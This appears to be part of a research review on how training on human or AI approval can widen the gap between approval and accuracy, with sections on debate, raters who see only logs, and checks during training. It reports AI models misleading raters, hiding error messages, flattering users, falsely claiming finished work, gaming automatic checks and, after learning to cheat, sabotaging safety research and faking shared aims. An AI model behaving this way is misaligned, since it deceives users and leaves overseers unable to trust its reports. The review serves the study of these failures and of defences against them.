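| Task | Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +7 to +14 | 99% | 98% |
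| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +16 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the false rejection rate barely changed. There, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking and general ability, since the pairs that improved were also the most capable.

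Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds changed almost no verdicts. Adding a second adviser who independently defended an answer did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit came from the critic's independent check rather than from extra text.

These results measure how well a judge labels answers, while the DeepMind experiment measured what happens when a model trains on the labels. A critic that gives its honest opinion can help a judge immediately, but a critic rewarded for winning has a reason to bluff. Both studies still suggest that the judge's willingness to check arguments matters. The DeepMind judge worked through the mathematics when it had room to reason, but accepted fabricated quotations when it didn't.

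### Which domains suit debate

Debate is most promising where a critic can find something that the judge would have missed but can confirm quickly. This is often possible with code. A critic can supply an input that a programmer reading a plausible assertion wouldn't think to try, and the judge can run it to see whether the assertion holds. Similarly, a critic can show that code is insecure by demonstrating an attack. Debate works less well for maintainability, because the judge can't check a prediction that code will be hard to change by running it.

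In mathematics, a false claim in a proof often has a short counterexample, like the step of length 2 that refuted the argument about log-concavity. A critic who pointed it out would probably have changed the verdict of the AI judge that gave that proof full marks. A hundred-page research proof could more easily contain a mistake that no critic can find.

Debate can help people judge historical claims even though these lack automatic checks, because an opponent can supply what a misleading account leaves out, for example by quoting a deportation order. This requires a trusted way to verify quotations, as in the QuALITY experiments, but archives are much larger than the short stories used there. Debate could also create false balance by giving a settled fact and its denial the same number of words. This risk is a concern because some AI judges became less accurate after a debate on questions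 they could mostly answer alone.

In medicine, the COVID-19 experiment suggests that debaters who cite sources can help people judge factual claims. It did not involve individual patients, and a patient may be unable to tell whether a guideline one side quotes applies to them. A doctor could check more of what the opponent says. Debate helps least with forecasts and questions of value, since an opponent can raise new considerations but can't produce anything that would settle the question for the judge.

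## What training on approval does to the gap

Training on approval can widen the gap even if the raters' judgment doesn't change, because the model learns to write more of the wrong answers they fail to catch.

### How training finds the errors that raters miss

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a hard question. It gives the correct answer 20% of the time, and raters approve this answer 95% of the time. It makes an ordinary mistake 79% of the time, which raters approve 10% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it makes a very convincing mistake, which raters always approve. These raters look reliable, since their false acceptance rate f is 0.11 and their discrimination is 0.84.

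At first, training mainly makes the correct answer more common, because raters seldom approve the ordinary mistake and the model seldom gives the convincing one. Once the ordinary mistake has almost vanished, further training favours the convincing mistake over the correct answer, because raters approve the mistake every time and the correct answer only 95% of the time.

How far this goes depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best trade-off between approval and this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its approval rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

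$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{starting probability} \times e^{\,\text{approval rate}/\beta}$$

For this question, the formula gives the following results.

| | Correct answers | Approval | False acceptance (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 28% | 0.11 |
| β = 0.1 | 92% | 95% | 0.99 |
| β = 0.02 | 62% | 97% | 1.00 |
| β = 0.01 | 12% | 99% | 1.00 |

With the strongest penalty, training succeeds in terms of accuracy, but f has already risen to 0.99 because nearly all the remaining errors are the kind raters miss. As the penalty weakens, approval rises slightly while accuracy falls sharply, so a developer who could see only approval would choose the last row.

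Random mistakes by the raters would not have this effect. If they approved 11% of each kind of wrong answer, a weaker penalty would only bring accuracy closer to 100%. But accuracy can improve only if the model sometimes finds the correct answer. Otherwise, the model can gain approval only by making more convincing mistakes.

### People judging a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect on human raters. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

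The team used automatic stand-ins for human approval during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on people's general preferences among chatbot answers. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

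People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance (f), before and after |
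|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 0.41, 0.65 |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 0.47, 0.70 |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 0.30, 0.48 |

Accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated f only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in f doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training.

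Raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but raters found the mistake by reading the code because its structure was clear. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%. Its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow, so raters relied on testing it, and it passed every test they wrote. On the reading task, the trained model's answers contained fewer contradictions and more believable made-up evidence, such as statistics.

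As a control, the team also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and f rose much less, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the reading experiment's training code. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before the model received them, and it gave the reward model no passage at all. The paper estimates that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore usually had no way to find the correct answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, so training could teach the model little except persuasion.

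Chandna and her co-authors repeated the version with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the newer model or the new prompt must also have mattered. The researchers did not repeat the other two versions or have people judge the answers.

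Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. That is reasonable for modeling hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. They said shortening inputs this way is common when computing power is limited.

The reading figures are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They still show that tricks learned from a reward model with no access to the passage also worked on people who had the passage. The programming result is sounder, but the code truncated about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

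### An AI judge that approves almost everything

A model can also lack the right answer because the question is too hard for it. Zhou created this situation with grade-school math problems and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model had to answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It then judged its own answers without an answer key, and training made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. Zhou used an answer key only for measurement.

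After two rounds, the judge's approval rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%, and its discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's approval and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about three points. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

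Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after it. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a different family of models, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model.

Panels did not solve the problem. Zhou tried one that accepted an answer only if judges from all three families did, and in the most favourable of three runs it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. Judges with unrelated errors would have passed about 47% in that run, so shared errors explain part of the failure, but most of it came from each judge accepting so many wrong answers. When the panel's verdict became the training reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a judge outside the panel also became easier to fool.

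Telling the judge to work out the problem for itself and reject answers when uncertain left f at 0.719. Requiring it to write down its own answer first, and then compare it with the model's, cut f to 0.012, even though the judge could see the model's answer the whole time. The rule works because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its f therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 0.07 on these problems.

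Zhou also trained with a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy hardly changed.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. This one solved 93% of them, so its own answers were nearly as good as an answer key. On programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The remedy offers little protection on questions that no available judge can answer, which are the ones where developers most need help.

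Training also does not always lead a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the gap widened in three of five runs, from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. In the other two, approval did not rise.

### The model's error rate and the subject

Zhou also measured the gap on other tasks, sometimes with training and sometimes by testing the judge without it. In one row of the table, the judge picked the answer it rated highest out of 16, which selects for the judge's approval without changing the model.

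| Task | What happened before the measurement | Accuracy at the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, little reasoning | Training | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Grade-school mathematics, full reasoning | Training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Harder competition mathematics | Nothing | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Programming | Nothing | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Programming | Judge picked from 16 answers | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Training | 0.89 | −0.04 |

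The first two rows are the most informative because they cover much the same mathematics. Letting the model reason raised its accuracy and left a gap of only 0.09 after training. The competition problems were harder, but their gap was small before any training because the model got most of them right. On problems from AIME, a still harder competition, letting the judge pick from 16 answers produced a gap of 0.35. The model's error rate therefore seems to matter more than the subject, though Zhou did not vary the two separately in every comparison.

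With full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the model gave few wrong answers. The gap could widen again if the developer used the same model and judge on harder questions.

Zhou proposes an early warning score that a developer could calculate before training by multiplying f by the share of answers that are wrong. This is the first term of the gap formula and makes sense as a rough guide, but it failed to rank four sizes of Qwen model correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model shows that a strict judge can still have weaknesses that ordinary answers don't reveal. It had the lowest warning score, 0.30, because its initial judge was the strictest of the four. After training, it had the second-largest gap, 0.62, and that same judge accepted 93% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

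### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

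The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings.

Before release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But its scores on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

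The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in it. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't come from user ratings. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and said it would add one.

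Most of these conversations have no answer key, so a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from this case. But it shows that a company with many experts and hundreds of millions of users can mistake approval for improvement.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' raters were short of time, and Zhou's judge did not work out the answers. Sometimes neither more time nor more skill would help, because the rater can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically.

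In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads the log afterwards. The agent can hide a command's error messages. If a program fails to install and the error is visible, the rater gives a low score. If the agent hides the error, the program doesn't appear in the log and the rater has to guess what happened.

Suppose a visible failure scores −5, a hidden failure would score −6 if the rater knew about it, and leaving the computer untouched scores 0. A rater who sees nothing in the log may think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. The expected score is then −0.6, so hiding the error earns a better score than showing it, even though the result is worse for the user. A more suspicious rater would remove this incentive, but would also mark down agents that had kept quiet for innocent reasons.

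Lang and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever the behaviour that looks best is not the behaviour that is best. Let J be how good the agent's work is on average and J_obs how good it looks to the rater. The difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overrates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underrates it. If each answer is simply right or wrong and the rater simply approves or rejects it, E⁺ is (1 − c)f and E⁻ is cm, which gives the formula for the approval gap.

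The agent that looks best to the rater has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the agent that does the best work, so the difference between J_obs and J must be larger. Either E⁺ has gone up or E⁻ has gone down. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ deceptive inflation, since the rater overestimates the agent more. They call a fall in E⁻ overjustification, in which the agent spends effort proving that it did good work when it could have done more of the work. For example, an agent might print pages of messages to show that an installation succeeded when the user wanted a short log.

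The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and that training finds the behaviour that looks best, so it describes the direction of training, not how far it will go. It also requires no intention to deceive, because hiding errors scores better.

In small simulations, giving the training procedure an exact description of what the rater could see and what they believed led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In practice nobody has such a description, and even an exact one sometimes leaves the rater's real preferences ambiguous.

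The problem has become more pressing as agents do longer tasks and people read only their reports. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Even an expert who read only the report would have no reason to withhold approval.

### Automatic checks can be gamed too

Verifiable rewards remove the rater, but a model can still earn them without doing what the developer wanted. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for correct final answers that models had reached by guessing, numerical search or fitting a remembered formula. The share of solutions with such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct had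 been reached through shortcuts.

Not all of these are errors. One problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. The problem's author had wanted a derivation, but the answer is certainly right. Rewarding that answer does harm only if the developer wanted to teach the derivation. Fitting a remembered formula to the data is more worrying, because the same habit will give wrong answers elsewhere.

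The percentages are also uncertain because the AI detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts identified, and about a third of the solutions it flagged were ones the experts had considered sound.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for agents that run code, and reports that the agents took them in 20.8% to 76.1% of runs, depending on the model. Warning the agents against shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

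Engineers can at least repair a faulty check. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during one training run. One collection had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the original solution in the project's history. Engineers had audited the tasks before training, but more flaws emerged as increasingly capable models tried to maximise the reward. A verifiable reward therefore needs checking during training as well as before it.

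### Whether the harm stays in one subject

Convincing errors in one subject may spread beyond it, which makes even a few of them harder for a developer to accept. The best-known evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on the tests also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

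Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then tested it in unrelated situations, including one where it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these situations, while models trained on a repaired version of the tasks did not.

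Other attempts have found less misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on similar tasks. The models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but the effects on their other behaviour were inconsistent. One model framed the colleague in 65% of tests, yet its average rate of bad behaviour across all the tests was 12.8%. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed when it learned to cheat from hints in its prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking showed some deceptive behaviour but scored 0% on the main test of misalignment.

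Cheating may spread more readily than general misbehaviour. *Countdown-Code* reports that reinforcement learning spread reward hacking beyond the tasks on which models had learned it, and that contaminating 1% of the earlier training examples was enough to start the hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), researchers strengthened the internal activity associated with reward hacking while a model wrote short stories, and the model became less honest. This suggests that reward hacking and dishonesty are linked inside the model, though it doesn't show that training would produce that link.

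The wider effects seem to depend on what the model has learned to associate with cheating. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models cheated just as much but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. Training a model beforehand on documents that presented cheating as harmless made it speak favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

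All of this evidence comes from models that exploited tests or learned from examples of such exploits. A model that gives a persuasive wrong diagnosis may have no better answer and may not associate what it is doing with cheating. In that case, its training might not affect its honesty in other domains. We therefore can't tell from the coding experiments whether approval-based training in medicine would make a model more deceptive when it answers history questions.

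Habits of style seem more likely to spread from one subject to another. Confidence, length and agreement with the user win approval in many subjects, so they are not specific to the subject in which the model learned them. The GPT-4o update is consistent with this, since the model became too agreeable about people's doubts, plans and anger. But its users had rated conversations on all kinds of subjects, so the update is weak evidence that such habits spread between subjects.

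### Conditions for training on approval

The first condition concerns the errors that training can find, and not the average error. On each question, raters must approve the correct answer more often than the most convincing wrong answer within the model's reach:

$$1 - m > f_{\max}$$

Here m is the false rejection rate on that question, and f_max is the approval rate of the most convincing wrong answer. The raters in the opening example did not meet this condition because they approved the correct answer 95% of the time and the convincing mistake every time. If they had approved that mistake 90% of the time, their average f would hardly have changed, but weakening the penalty would have brought accuracy towards 100%.

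Developers can't inspect every answer a model might learn to write, but they can look for bad ones before training. They can have the model write many answers to each question, let the raters pick their favourites, and check whether those are right more often than the others. In Zhou's programming experiment, picking from 16 answers raised approval sharply but left accuracy almost unchanged, which would have been a good reason not to train on that judge. Passing such a test is weaker evidence in a judge's favour, because training explores far more than 16 answers. A tougher test would be to train a separate model to mislead the raters and measure how often it succeeds.

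The second condition is an independent check on a random sample of answers, repeated during training. If approval rises and accuracy on the sample does not, the developer should stop. The sample can be small compared with the training data. If a check of 300 random approved answers finds no errors, the error rate among all approved answers is probably below 1%. Measuring f takes more work because only wrong answers count towards it. If a model is right 90% of the time, checking 1,000 answers yields about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate f to within about ten percentage points.

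The check must also use evidence that the raters did not use. More ratings from the same users would not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and more AI judges did not expose the errors in Zhou's experiment. For an agent that installs software, the check should examine the computer rather than the log. The developer also has to keep the results out of the reward and avoid repeatedly choosing between model versions by their scores on one sample, since that gradually turns the sample into a training target.

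Finally, the training must not damage the model's answers in other subjects. Developers can't detect this by testing only the training questions, so they need to test accuracy and honesty in other subjects before and after training. For example, if they train a model on users' approval of its travel advice, they should also check whether it has become more willing to agree with users' mistaken ideas about medicine.
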